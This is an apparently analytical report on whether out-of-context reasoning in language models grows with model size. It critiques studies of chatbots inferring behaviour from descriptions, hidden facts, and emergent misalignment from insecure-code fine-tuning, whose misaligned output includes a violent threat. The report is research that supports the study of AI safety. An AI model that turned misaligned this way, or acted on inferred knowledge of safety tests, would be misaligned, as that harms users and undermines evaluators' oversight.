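The study's comparison of three model sizes found no improvement, but it covered only the people who had never appeared in combined texts. Accuracy might still rise with size for people who had. A forecaster who cites the study as evidence of a flat trend should say which group it describes, because a large commercial model has probably seen many facts in combination, and outsiders don't know which ones.

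### More like pretraining, or an artefact?

Berglund and colleagues present paraphrasing as a way to make fine-tuning resemble pretraining. A sceptic might reply that they kept adding help until the model showed the ability, and then measured how the effect of that help changed with model size.

Evidence from pretraining also supports the researchers' view that models learn facts better from paraphrases than from repeated copies of the same text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on building a large language model, describes adding rewritten versions of factual web documents to the pretraining data. This improved the score on a test of factual knowledge by about 3 percentage points in a short run, whereas repeating the data had not solved the problem. Karmim and colleagues gave their models five versions of every biography, with the facts in different orders, because earlier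 work had shown that models otherwise fail to recall single facts reliably.

A control run from the chatbot study is also evidence that the effect is real. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-1 7B on the chatbot documents and another on the same documents without Pangolin's descriptions. They then rewarded both for writing positive film reviews as Pangolin, with a much larger, undisclosed reward for writing in German. The copy trained on the descriptions was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its total reward reached about 9.2. The other copy never found the German reward and stayed at about 0.95. Their fine-tuning data differed by less than 10%, so the descriptions must have made the difference.

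Resemblance to pretraining can't fully explain why paraphrases work, though. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupted parts of the text the model reads in training, which makes the documents look less natural. This gave some of the benefit of paraphrases with fewer resources, and combining the two worked best. Both methods may work by stopping a model from memorising an exact string of words. The paper tested factual questions, so the result may not apply to acting on a description.

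"Artefact" is too strong a word for the effect of paraphrases, because they state a fact many times but never show the behaviour. It is a fairer criticism of the demonstrations, which account for 20 of davinci's 37 points and each spell out the step from a description to a reply. Pretraining data may also pair descriptions with behaviour, such as an article about a chatbot next to a transcript of it, but how often this happens is a guess.

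Even if paraphrasing is realistic, 300 paraphrases is the right number only for facts that appear about that often. Thousands of pages might discuss a famous safety test, while an obscure one might appear in a single academic paper. The slope for few paraphrases may be the better guide to the obscure test, but that slope is missing.

### Run the recipe at every size

The most useful check is to vary the number of paraphrases at every model size. For example, a study could use 1, 10, 30, 100 and 300 wordings of each description, repeated as needed to make 300 documents, each with and without demonstrations. With four model sizes and three seeds, that is 120 fine-tuning runs. The results would fit the equation

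*y*ᵢᵣ = *a*ᵣ + *b*ᵣ log₁₀ *N*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *w*ᵢᵣ + *e*ᵢᵣ

where *r* is the recipe, *w*ᵢᵣ is how well that recipe happens to suit model *i*, and the other terms are as before. The study should report *b*ᵣ, the slope, for each recipe separately.

Four models are still too few to estimate any one slope well, but they can give a better estimate of the difference between two slopes, because subtracting a model's score under one recipe from its score under another removes *u*ᵢ, the model's own deviation from the trend. If the slope stops changing between 100 and 300 wordings, the exact number of wordings matters little for common facts. If the slope is still rising at 300, the 49% forecast applies only to that recipe.

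The training settings need tuning separately at each model size. In the reversal study, Berglund and colleagues chose them on the smallest GPT-3 model and used them for the rest. Doing this, or developing a recipe on a 70-billion-parameter model and using it for smaller ones, could bias the slope of the trend. It also helps to measure how varied the documents are, because *SPA* (2026) found that methods that use reinforcement learning to generate training texts lose variety as they produce more, which makes extra documents less and less useful.

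For two-hop questions, the study should test three kinds of chain at several model sizes: two invented facts, an invented fact followed by a familiar one, and the reverse. It should record the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy. A pretraining study like Karmim and colleagues' should repeat its comparison of model sizes on the people whose facts the model has already seen combined.

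## Check what a commercial fine-tuning service hides

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned all four GPT-3 models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI kept part of the training method secret. If the service did not train davinci and ada equally thoroughly, some of the 10.5-point slope reflects that difference instead of model size.

### What a customer cannot see

A customer may not know the model's size or which weights the training changes. A service can update every weight, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the services of OpenAI and Google. Google let customers set an "adapter size", which suggests LoRA or something similar, but OpenAI did not say whether it used such a method.

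The choice of which weights to train could affect the results. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that training only 3% to 25% of a model's parameters made some hidden behaviours more prominent. The effect was strong enough to distinguish models with a hidden behaviour from otherwise identical models without it. The paper did not test out-of-context reasoning.

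OpenAI also partly hides the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Customers can choose the batch size (the number of documents per update), the number of passes through the data and a learning-rate multiplier, but they don't know the rate that it multiplies. Berglund and colleagues set the multiplier to 0.4, or 40% of the rate that OpenAI had used in pretraining. Developers usually pretrain larger models at lower rates, so the same multiplier probably meant smaller steps for davinci than for ada. Smaller steps may well have been appropriate, but customers had no way to check.

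OpenAI also screens the documents for unsafe content. *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* (2023) describes two automatic systems that do this, one based on GPT-4. Descriptions of Pangolin are unlikely to trigger them, but screening could interfere with a study of whether a model can piece together a hazardous fact, especially if the researchers can't tell which documents the filter removed.

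Finally, a company can change the software that runs a model without the customer doing anything. In June 2022, a software update disrupted OpenAI's fine-tuned models, and engineers reversed it about an hour after the first public notice, according to OpenAI's *Degradation in serving fine tuned models* (2022). OpenAI announced that problem, and there is no evidence that an unannounced change affected any of the studies discussed here. But a customer would struggle to detect one, because even repeating a run with the same seed and settings may give different results in rare cases, according to Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*.

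### Hidden cities, coins and functions

These gaps matter most for *Connecting the Dots*, which compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Besides the hidden-cities task, Treutlein and colleagues used four more in which a model had to infer a fact from indirect evidence. The table shows how many models they fine-tuned for each task and with what settings.

| Task | Training documents | GPT-3.5 runs | GPT-4 runs | Batch size | Learning-rate multiplier |
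|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify five cities from distances and directions | 25,225 | 10 | 5 | 32 | 10 |
| Learn the biases of four coins from single flips | 6,000, four passes | 24 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Learn 19 functions from inputs and outputs | 96,000 | 10 | 0 | 64 | 8 |
| Learn which two unnamed functions produced the data | 6,000 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Learn eight variables, each 0 or 1, from whether sums of them are odd or even | 32,000 | 10 | 5 | 64 | 10 |

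On the cities task, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. It assigned a 57% probability to the right local food among five options, even when the other four came from nearby countries. On the last task in the table, it assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of a variable.

The coin results were more mixed. Two coins were fair and the other two favoured heads or tails, with a probability of 70% in half the runs and 80% in the rest. GPT-3.5 could often say which side a coin favoured but couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one, whereas GPT-4 did well on both questions. When the researchers asked whether the bias was 70% or 80%, every model preferred 80%. Models trained on 80% preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to correctly identify the training data of 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

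GPT-3.5 could write a Python definition for most of the simple functions it had learned, but the results were erratic. It was right about 65% of the time for *x* − 1 and showed no sign of success for *x* + 5. On the two unnamed functions, it scored poorly but still beat the baseline.

GPT-4 had the higher average score on each of the four tasks that the researchers gave to both models. (One sentence in the paper's appendix swaps the models' names.) All four tasks compare the same two models, so together they provide only one comparison of scale. Better pretraining data, for example, could have helped GPT-4 on all four.

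The comparison also used more than one version of GPT-3.5. The version differed between the coins, the functions, and the cities and variables, while GPT-4 was the June 2023 version throughout. The researchers switched versions for the unnamed functions because OpenAI limited how much customers could fine-tune each version.

Treutlein and colleagues chose the training settings in preliminary experiments on GPT-3.5 alone. According to their post announcing the paper, they also chose the tasks and questions using GPT-3.5. This would normally favour GPT-3.5, which makes GPT-4's lead more convincing. They did fewer runs with GPT-4 because of the cost, so its averages are less precise, but that shouldn't bias them.

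None of this shows that size caused the lead. The researchers warn that the two models could differ in architecture and fine-tuning method. One of the researchers says in a comment below the post that there isn't enough information for firm conclusions about scaling.

They could partly check whether GPT-4 had simply learned the training data better. On three of the four tasks it had not, since both models did about equally well on new examples of the training task. On the cities task, GPT-4's typical error in predicting a distance was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5, so better learning of the distances may explain some of its lead there.

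In the coin experiment, models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time predicted heads more than 90% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback may have made the models overconfident, or that the fine-tuning service may contain some "secret finetuning logic". They couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the training code.

### The one test on models of known size

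Treutlein and colleagues also ran the variables task ten times on each of two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This time they controlled the training, and used LoRA with the same batch size, number of updates and peak learning rate for both models.

The 8-billion-parameter model was better at stating the value of a variable, while the 70-billion-parameter model was better at using that value in code, for example to decide which of two words to print. This is also only one pair of models, and a learning rate that suits one size may not suit the other. But the result shows that the larger model's advantage in the GPT comparison doesn't automatically carry over to models whose sizes we know.

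Each Llama run also had far more training, with 6,000 updates on 384,000 documents, compared with 500 updates on 32,000 documents for the GPT models (own calculation). This makes comparing scores across the two families risky, even on identical questions.

### How training settings can create or hide a slope

Suppose that a model's score rises towards a ceiling as training continues:

*y* = *A*(1 − *e*^(−*rt*))

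Here *A* is the score after unlimited training, *t* is the number of updates, and *r* is how fast the model learns from each one. A customer can choose *t*, but *r* depends partly on the hidden learning rate and on which weights the service updates.

The table gives two invented examples. In the upper one, the larger model is actually better, but it learns more slowly, so the results show no gain. In the lower one, the models are equally good, but the smaller one learns more slowly, so the larger one looks better.

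| | Ceiling, small model | Ceiling, large model | *rt*, small | *rt*, large | Score, small | Score, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain hidden | 40% | 60% | 3 | 1 | 38% | 38% |
| False gain created | 40% | 40% | 1 | 3 | 25% | 38% |

In the GPT-3 family, davinci is the most important model to train properly because it has high leverage on the fitted line. If poor settings had lowered its score by 27 points, the four models would have scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 10%, and the line would have been flat (own calculation).

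Probably none of the GPT-3 models was severely undertrained, because even the smallest could recall the chatbots' descriptions. But acting on the descriptions may take more training than recalling them, so one of the models could still have been mildly undertrained.

The settings for LLaMA-1 are public but very different. The table compares the settings for the chatbot experiment, in which each model was trained for one pass through 3,150 documents. The numbers of updates were calculated for this report.

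| | GPT-3 | LLaMA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the training | OpenAI | The researchers |
| Batch size | 8 | 512 or 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 40% of an undisclosed rate | 0.00001 |
| Updates in one pass | About 394 | About 6 or 3 |

An update based on 1,024 documents is more reliable than one based on 8, but a model that gets only three such updates has little opportunity to learn. LLaMA-1 7B still repeated Quokka's fixed sentence 76% of the time, so either a few updates were enough or the published settings are incomplete.

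The batch size depended on the number of chips in use, and Berglund and colleagues do not say which LLaMA-1 model had which batch size. If the 13-billion-parameter model had the larger batches, it made only half as many updates as the smaller model, which could partly explain why their average scores were only one point apart. Researchers who train models in-house can control such differences, but they still have to do so and report it.

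### What an audit of the services found

The *FineTuneBench* audit trained five closed models on news stories, invented people, changed medical guidelines and renamed programming functions. Wu and colleagues kept the default learning rate, used a batch size of 1 and went through the invented facts up to 30 times. The table shows accuracy on the questions about the invented people.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
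|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training data | 100% | 99% | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| The same questions reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Comparisons of two people, before training | 37% | 35% | 34% | 36% | 35% |
| Comparisons of two people, after training | 30% | 29% | 39% | 31% | 33% |

On the reworded questions, the smaller model, GPT-4o mini, beat GPT-4o by 70 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models may find it easier to memorise new facts. The default settings may also have suited GPT-4o mini better, but the researchers tried other learning rates and batch sizes in small experiments and found no improvement, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question without the true learning rates.

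The comparisons are closer to out-of-context reasoning, since a question such as "Is Labigih heavier than Faqapi?" requires facts about two people. GPT-4o was the only model whose accuracy rose, from 34% to 39%, but Wu and colleagues did not count this as an improvement. A forecaster could conclude that the larger OpenAI model was much worse or slightly better, depending on which questions they used.

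The Gemini models show why recall must be tested before reasoning. They could barely repeat the facts in their training data, and often replied that no such person existed. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome an earlier tendency to refuse such questions. A low score on a reasoning test would not have shown whether these models could reason from the facts, because they hadn't learned them.

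Wu and colleagues published the audit in November 2024. Its specific results may not apply to newer services, which no comparable study seems to have examined.

### Which experiments can still be repeated

OpenAI has retired most of the closed models in these studies. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and, for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI list.

| Model | Experiments | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
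| GPT-3 ada, babbage, curie and davinci | Chatbots; reversed facts | 4 January 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 0613 | Functions, named and unnamed | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 1106 | Coins | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 0125 | Cities; variables; *FineTuneBench* | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4, version 0613 | Treutlein and colleagues' GPT-4 runs | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | *FineTuneBench* | 14 January 2027 |

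OpenAI shut down the fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 along with the originals. It kept the fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available for longer, but scheduled their shutdown for 23 October 2026. Researchers can therefore no longer test new prompts or extra seeds on the old models.

In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI told customers to fine-tune replacements on newer models. For GPT-3, it recommended babbage-002 in place of ada and babbage, and davinci-002 in place of curie and davinci. This left two sizes instead of four, too few to repeat the trend. OpenAI stopped new training on both replacements in October 2024.

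OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new runs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the models available in mid-2026 as GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. Nano's shutdown date was 23 October 2026, and the other two shut down on 14 January 2027, so a model fine-tuned on the last possible day will be usable for only eight days.

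Other services still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Fine-tuning overview* listed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2026, along with open models such as Llama 3.1 and Phi 4. Microsoft's *Fine-tuning* also lists Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The open models are better for a scaling study because their sizes are public and another group can repeat the training on its own hardware.

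### The case for using these services

Researchers had good reason to accept this secrecy. In 2023 and 2024, many of the strongest models were closed, and a fine-tuning service was often the only way to teach them a new fact. Treutlein and colleagues depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-4 and received credits to pay for it. If they had waited for full disclosure, they would have had no fine-tuning results for GPT-4.

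The hidden details also matter much less for showing that an ability exists than for measuring how it grows. A model that trains only on distances and then names Paris has inferred the city, whatever learning rate the service used. The Llama 3 runs support this, since their training method is known and both sizes beat the baseline on the variables task.

A company may also train its models better than outsiders would. OpenAI's engineers could choose sensible defaults for each model size, while the LLaMA-1 models in the chatbot experiment may have had only three to six updates. When one service trains a whole family, as OpenAI's did with GPT-3, it may also use a more consistent method than several independent laboratories would.

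This defence is weaker in late 2026, because the closed models that OpenAI and Microsoft list for fine-tuning are generations behind OpenAI's best. To estimate a slope, it now makes more sense to fine-tune several sizes of an open model and report how well each one recalls the training facts. Fine-tuning some of the same models through a commercial service as well would show how much the service changes the scores.

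## Decide whether open and closed families can share one trend

A line fitted to four sizes of GPT-3 has two degrees of freedom. Adding two sizes of an open family would raise that to four and cut the multiplier for a 95% interval from 4.30 to 2.78, if both families follow the same line. Meinke and Evans (2023) gave the same task to four GPT-3 and two Llama-2 models in *Tell, Don't Show*. The families differed in how large the effect was and whether it grew with model size.

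### Statements that contradict the examples

The models were trained on 300 short teacher profiles written by GPT-4. Each profile followed a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:" and gave the teacher's gender, name and age, and a one-sentence description. In half the runs, about 80% of the European teachers were men and about 80% of the African teachers were women. The other runs reversed the genders.

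Meinke and Evans left six countries out of the profiles, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia. The training data instead contained statements about them in 200 wordings, for example that Italy has almost no male teachers. According to these statements, nearly all teachers were women in one country on each continent and men in the other. A model could expect an Italian teacher to be a man because of the European pattern, or a woman because of the statements. The test prompt, "Teacher from Italy:", contained neither the pattern nor the statements.

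The measure is how far the statements shift the model's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other:

*effect* = *s* × [ln(*p*₁(female)/*p*₁(male)) − ln(*p*₀(female)/*p*₀(male))]

Here *p*₁ is the probability after training on profiles and statements, and *p*₀ is the probability after training on profiles alone. The sign *s* is +1 if the statements described women and −1 if they described men, so a positive effect means the model moved towards the statements. The effect is measured in nats. If the profiles imply a 20% chance of a woman and the statements imply 90%, a model that followed the statements completely would show an effect of 3.6 nats.

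In a second condition, the training data also included correct statements about countries that did appear in the profiles, as evidence that the statements were reliable. The last column of the table shows the first condition's effects as probabilities (own calculation).

| Model | Parameters | Effect | Effect with correct statements added | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.4B | 0.31 | 0.61 | 25% |
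| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3B | 0.18 | 0.56 | 23% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 26% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Llama-2 7B | 7B | 1.46 | 1.61 | 52% |
| Llama-2 13B | 13B | 0.99 | 1.12 | 40% |

The smaller Llama-2 model shows nearly three times the effect of davinci, which is 25 times its size, and four times the effect of curie, which is almost the same size.

Meinke and Evans tested whether the models had only learned to associate "Italy" with "female". They prompted the models with capital cities instead of countries, wrote statements that named only cities, and replaced "male" and "female" with words like "men" and "women". The effects shrank but mostly remained statistically significant. In two other tasks, statements influenced whether Llama-2 7B Chat gave medical advice, with an effect of 0.58 nats, and davinci's weather reports, with an effect of 0.34 nats. Each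 of these tasks used only one model size, so neither adds evidence about the trend.

### What the four GPT-3 models show

A line fitted to the four GPT-3 effects rises by 0.10 nats for each tenfold increase in size (*p* about 0.16, 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30). In the second condition, the slope is 0.02 (*p* about 0.7; own calculations). Because of the chatbot results, Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on the statements, but they found no strong evidence of this.

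That falls short of evidence that there is no growth. The interval includes a slope three times the estimate, and the effect is larger in davinci than in ada in all eight comparisons the paper reports for GPT-3, including the checks for word association. But the effect rises from each model to the next larger one in only one of the eight comparisons, and all eight use the same four models.

Noise between runs is a bigger problem here than in the chatbot experiment. Davinci's effect averaged 0.69 over four runs and 0.52 over all eight, so the other four must have averaged about 0.35 (own calculation). These two sets of four runs differ by more than ada and davinci do.

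The results don't contradict the growth in the chatbot experiment. No examples of Pangolin speaking English competed with its description, whereas the statements about Italy conflicted with a pattern in the profiles. Models' ability to use a description could grow faster than their tendency to favor it over conflicting examples.

### One line, separate intercepts or separate slopes

There are three simple ways to combine families. With *k* standing for the family and *x* for log₁₀ of the parameter count, they are

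*y* = *a* + *bx* (one line)

*y* = *a*ₖ + *bx* (separate intercepts)

*y* = *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*x* (separate slopes)

Fitting one line to both families assumes that a Llama-2 model and a GPT-3 model of equal size would show the same effect. Fitting separate intercepts allows one family to show a larger effect at every size, but still assumes that a tenfold increase in size increases the effect by the same amount in both. Fitting separate slopes as well removes that assumption.

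A single line fitted to these six models has a slope of 0.17 nats (95% interval −0.55 to 0.88) and explains only 9% of the variation. Adding two models made the interval more than three times as wide as it was for GPT-3 alone, because the line misses Llama-2 7B by 0.8 nats.

With a separate intercept for each family, Llama-2 is about 0.86 nats above GPT-3, and the shared slope is 0.09, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.43. GPT-3 contributes 99% of the weight in that slope. The two Llama-2 sizes are so close together that they hardly affect it, even though the effect falls between them.

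Fitting separate slopes gives 0.10 for GPT-3 and −1.75 for Llama-2. The Llama-2 line passes exactly through its only two points, so there is no scatter from which to estimate the error in its slope. A forecaster could assume that Llama-2 has the same scatter as GPT-3, which gives *p* of about 0.06 for the difference between the slopes. But Llama-2's effects are several times larger, so its scatter may differ. Adding more families with two sizes each would not help, because fitting ten such families would take 20 constants for 20 scores, leaving no degrees of freedom. Each family needs at least three sizes to provide any information about scatter around its own line.

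### How pooling reverses a trend

A single line can also point in either direction, depending on which of the six models a study happens to include.

| Models in the fit | Change in effect per tenfold increase in size (nats) |
|---|---|
| Four GPT-3 models | +0.10 |
| Two Llama-2 models | −1.75 |
| All six | +0.17 |
| All except davinci | +0.57 |
| The three largest (Llama-2 7B and 13B, davinci) | −0.60 |

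I calculated these trends from the published effects. Without davinci, the two largest models are both Llama-2, so the gap between families makes the effect appear to grow strongly with size. If only the three largest models are included, the largest is davinci, a GPT-3 model, and the same gap makes the effect appear to decline steeply.

Pooling open and closed families can produce a downward trend even when the effect grows with size in both. In the test with capital cities, the effect rose from 0.08 in ada to 0.31 in davinci, and from 0.35 to 0.46 in Llama-2, but a line through the three largest models falls by 0.06 nats per tenfold increase in model size. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, is a serious risk in this field because the small models in a sample are often open and the largest ones closed.

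The capital-city results also show that the gap between families varies, so a forecaster could not measure it once and subtract it. Llama-2 7B nearly matched davinci on that test, but LLaMA-1 7B scored below curie in the chatbot experiment. Such gaps could come from differences in pretraining data or in fine-tuning settings, which OpenAI's service partly hid.

These two families can't usefully predict a third. Their intercepts differ by 0.86 nats, and two intercepts leave only one degree of freedom for estimating how much families vary. Even if the slope were known exactly, the 95% prediction interval for a new family's intercept would extend about 9 nats either side of the average (own calculation), which is more than twice the 3.6 nats between following the profiles and following the statements.

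### Thirteen models of emergent misalignment

Pooling families into one trend is easier to defend when there are more of them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compares 13 models on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated ones. This is related to out-of-context reasoning because the model generalises to something its training documents never state. However, emergent misalignment is a change in behaviour, not a conclusion that can be marked right or wrong.

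Researchers fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4o and 12 open models, one on examples of insecure code and the other on secure code. They gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1's secure-code copy wrote that it would end the friendship, while its insecure-code copy wrote a threat to the person with a gun. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for good behaviour. The effect is the secure-code copy's average score minus the insecure-code copy's, so a larger effect means more misalignment.

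The table averages the published results over seeds. Where it gives two effects for one size, the first is for a base model and the second is for a version trained further to follow instructions.

| Family | Effect at each size (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama | 8B: 0.07 and 0.20; 70B: 1.53 and −0.02 |
| Qwen | 4B: 0.00; 30B: 0.67 and 0.27; 235B: 1.12 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: −0.97; 120B: 0.23 |
| DeepSeek | 671B: 1.82 and 3.74 |
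| GPT-4o | about 200B: 2.38 |

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of *r* = 0.67 (*p* = 0.012) between size and effect. With 13 models, the 95% interval for *r* runs from about 0.19 to 0.89, so size could account for anything from 4% to 80% of the variation in effect. The interval comes from converting *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), whose standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 3), and converting the ends of the interval for *z* back to *r*.

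Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 13 models as independent. They include four pairs, each made up of models with the same size and family. If each pair counted as one model and *r* stayed at 0.67, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.92 (own calculation).

The correlation depends largely on the models with about 200 billion parameters or more. On a log scale, the published results for all 13 models give an *r* of 0.75, slightly above the reported figure, but the nine smaller models alone give only about 0.34, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.82 (own calculations).

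Family and size are also hard to separate. A single line through all 13 models rises by 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. If each family has its own intercept, the shared slope falls to 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.7 (own calculation). DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which have the largest effects, no longer influence the slope because each appears at only one size. The effect still seems to grow with size within the remaining families, but about half of the original slope came from differences between families.

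Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice on 12 models and found a stronger correlation, 0.90. This makes it less likely that the direction is an artifact of the insecure code, but it doesn't remove the overlap between size and family, which they acknowledge.

Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that found no significant relationship between size and misalignment (*r* = −0.63, *p* = 0.07), though larger models tended to be less misaligned rather than more. They attribute the difference to a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, below which the effect is rare. A threshold would explain why misalignment stays flat among small models, but it would not explain a decline, if the decline is real.

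Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size either. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored highest, at 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.001. Part of the Ministral score may come from a general loss of ability. The Qwen score may be low because of the model's unusual design, since the fine-tuning method left much of the network unchanged. None of the eight models is large enough to test the proposed threshold.

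Training length could also explain the size effect, because larger models might reach the same state sooner. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment appeared after 8 of about 40 updates, when the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen base model, it appeared only after 32 updates, and in only one of two runs. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default reduced the effect from 2.38 points to 0.56, a larger change than most of the differences between model sizes.

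### Errors on the horizontal axis

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. Schreiber and Goldstein used an estimate of 200 billion parameters from Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). Erdil inferred it from GPT-4o's speed and price, which suggested a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4. He warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

Such an error hardly affects the correlation. On the log scale, *r* is 0.73 if GPT-4o has 100 billion parameters and 0.77 if it has 400 billion (own calculation). The error could affect the threshold more. At 100 billion, GPT-4o would be smaller than GPT-OSS-120B but show strong misalignment, while GPT-OSS-120B shows almost none.

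Several of the models also have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters, arguing that the unused ones may still matter in fine-tuning. This is reasonable, but counting only the active parameters would move these models far to the left on the chart without moving the others.

Newer closed models are not necessarily larger than older ones. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were far smaller than the original GPT-4. Developers had begun to train smaller models on more text and, Erdil thought, on the outputs of larger models. A chart of ability against parameter count across these generations could slope downwards even if ability rose with size within each family.

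A forecaster could plot scores against training compute instead, but outsiders have to estimate that too. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that this total includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so forecasters can use the disclosure to lower their estimates overall but not to plot individual models.

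If every compute estimate were twice the true value, the line would shift sideways and its slope would stay the same. Errors that differ between models can change the slope. Suppose a score rises by 10 points between two models, and the larger appears to have used ten times as much compute. If the larger model's compute is overestimated by a factor of three and the smaller model's is correct, the true slope is about 19 points per tenfold increase in compute, not 10.

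Random errors flatten a trend as well. On average,

*measured slope* ≈ *true slope* × *V*ₓ / (*V*ₓ + *V*ₑ)

where *V*ₓ is the variance of the true log sizes and *V*ₑ the variance of the errors. If the log sizes have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the errors one of 0.3, which is a factor of two, the measured slope is only 64% of the true one. The usual prediction interval doesn't include this error.

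Some compute estimates are also circular. When a developer discloses too little, the research group Epoch AI sometimes estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A chart that plots another test score against this estimate is partly comparing two measures of ability, so a good fit is weak evidence about how the score depends on compute.

### General capability as an alternative

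A forecaster could use general ability openly instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its basic form, a model with ability *θ* has an expected score on benchmark *j* of

*σ*(*α*ⱼ(*θ* − *δ*ⱼ))

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *δ*ⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*ⱼ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as enough benchmarks overlap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 152 to 158. The index therefore covers closed models and comes with a stated uncertainty, neither of which is true of most guesses about their size.

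Plotting the effect against ability instead of size might bring GPT-3 and Llama-2 closer together. Llama-2 came out three years after GPT-3, and its 7-billion-parameter model could be much closer to davinci in ability than in size. But the two families' trends would still run in opposite directions, because Llama-2 13B is the more capable of the two Llama-2 models and showed the smaller effect in the main experiment.

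The main difficulty with recent models is that general ability includes what they can do with a written chain of thought. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's post, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 on the same index against o3's 149. If reasoning without a chain of thought improves with better pretraining, as the OpenAI study of monitorability suggests, the index would rank o3 higher on an ability where GPT-4.5 may be stronger.

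Anthropic's scores also can't be plotted on the same axis as Epoch AI's. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic adapted the public index and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with little overlap to connect the two scales.

Using any capability score adds a step to the forecast, because a future model's score must itself be predicted. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) distinguish one-step methods, which predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, from two-step methods, which first predict general ability and then use that to predict the benchmark score. Any error in the first step carries into the second. Using release date avoids measurement error, but a trend over time combines the effect of model size with the effects of every other change developers made.

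Pretraining loss is closer to the ability in question. But companies measure it on different text, so OpenAI's published losses can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. With open models, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring each model's loss on the same recent documents, in bits per character. They could then plot out-of-context scores against loss and then against parameter count, with a separate intercept for each family. If the gaps between families are smaller on the loss plot and the slopes agree, there is a case for one trend. Researchers could include closed models only if the companies' services revealed the probabilities needed to calculate the loss.

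## Test the forecast on models left out of the fit

One way to test how far to trust a trend is to leave out one model, fit the trend to the others and compare the prediction with the omitted model's score. With GPT-3, davinci is the obvious model to leave out, because predicting its score from the three smaller models means extrapolating to a larger model, as a real forecast does. This test has been possible since 2023, when Berglund and colleagues published the chatbot scores.

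### Predicting davinci from the smaller models

With the default prompt, ada, babbage and curie scored 10%, 14% and 29%. A straight line fitted to these three scores rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in size and predicts 49% for davinci, which actually scored 37%. (All the calculations in this test are this report's own. The 49% forecast for a model ten times davinci's size is the same number by coincidence.)

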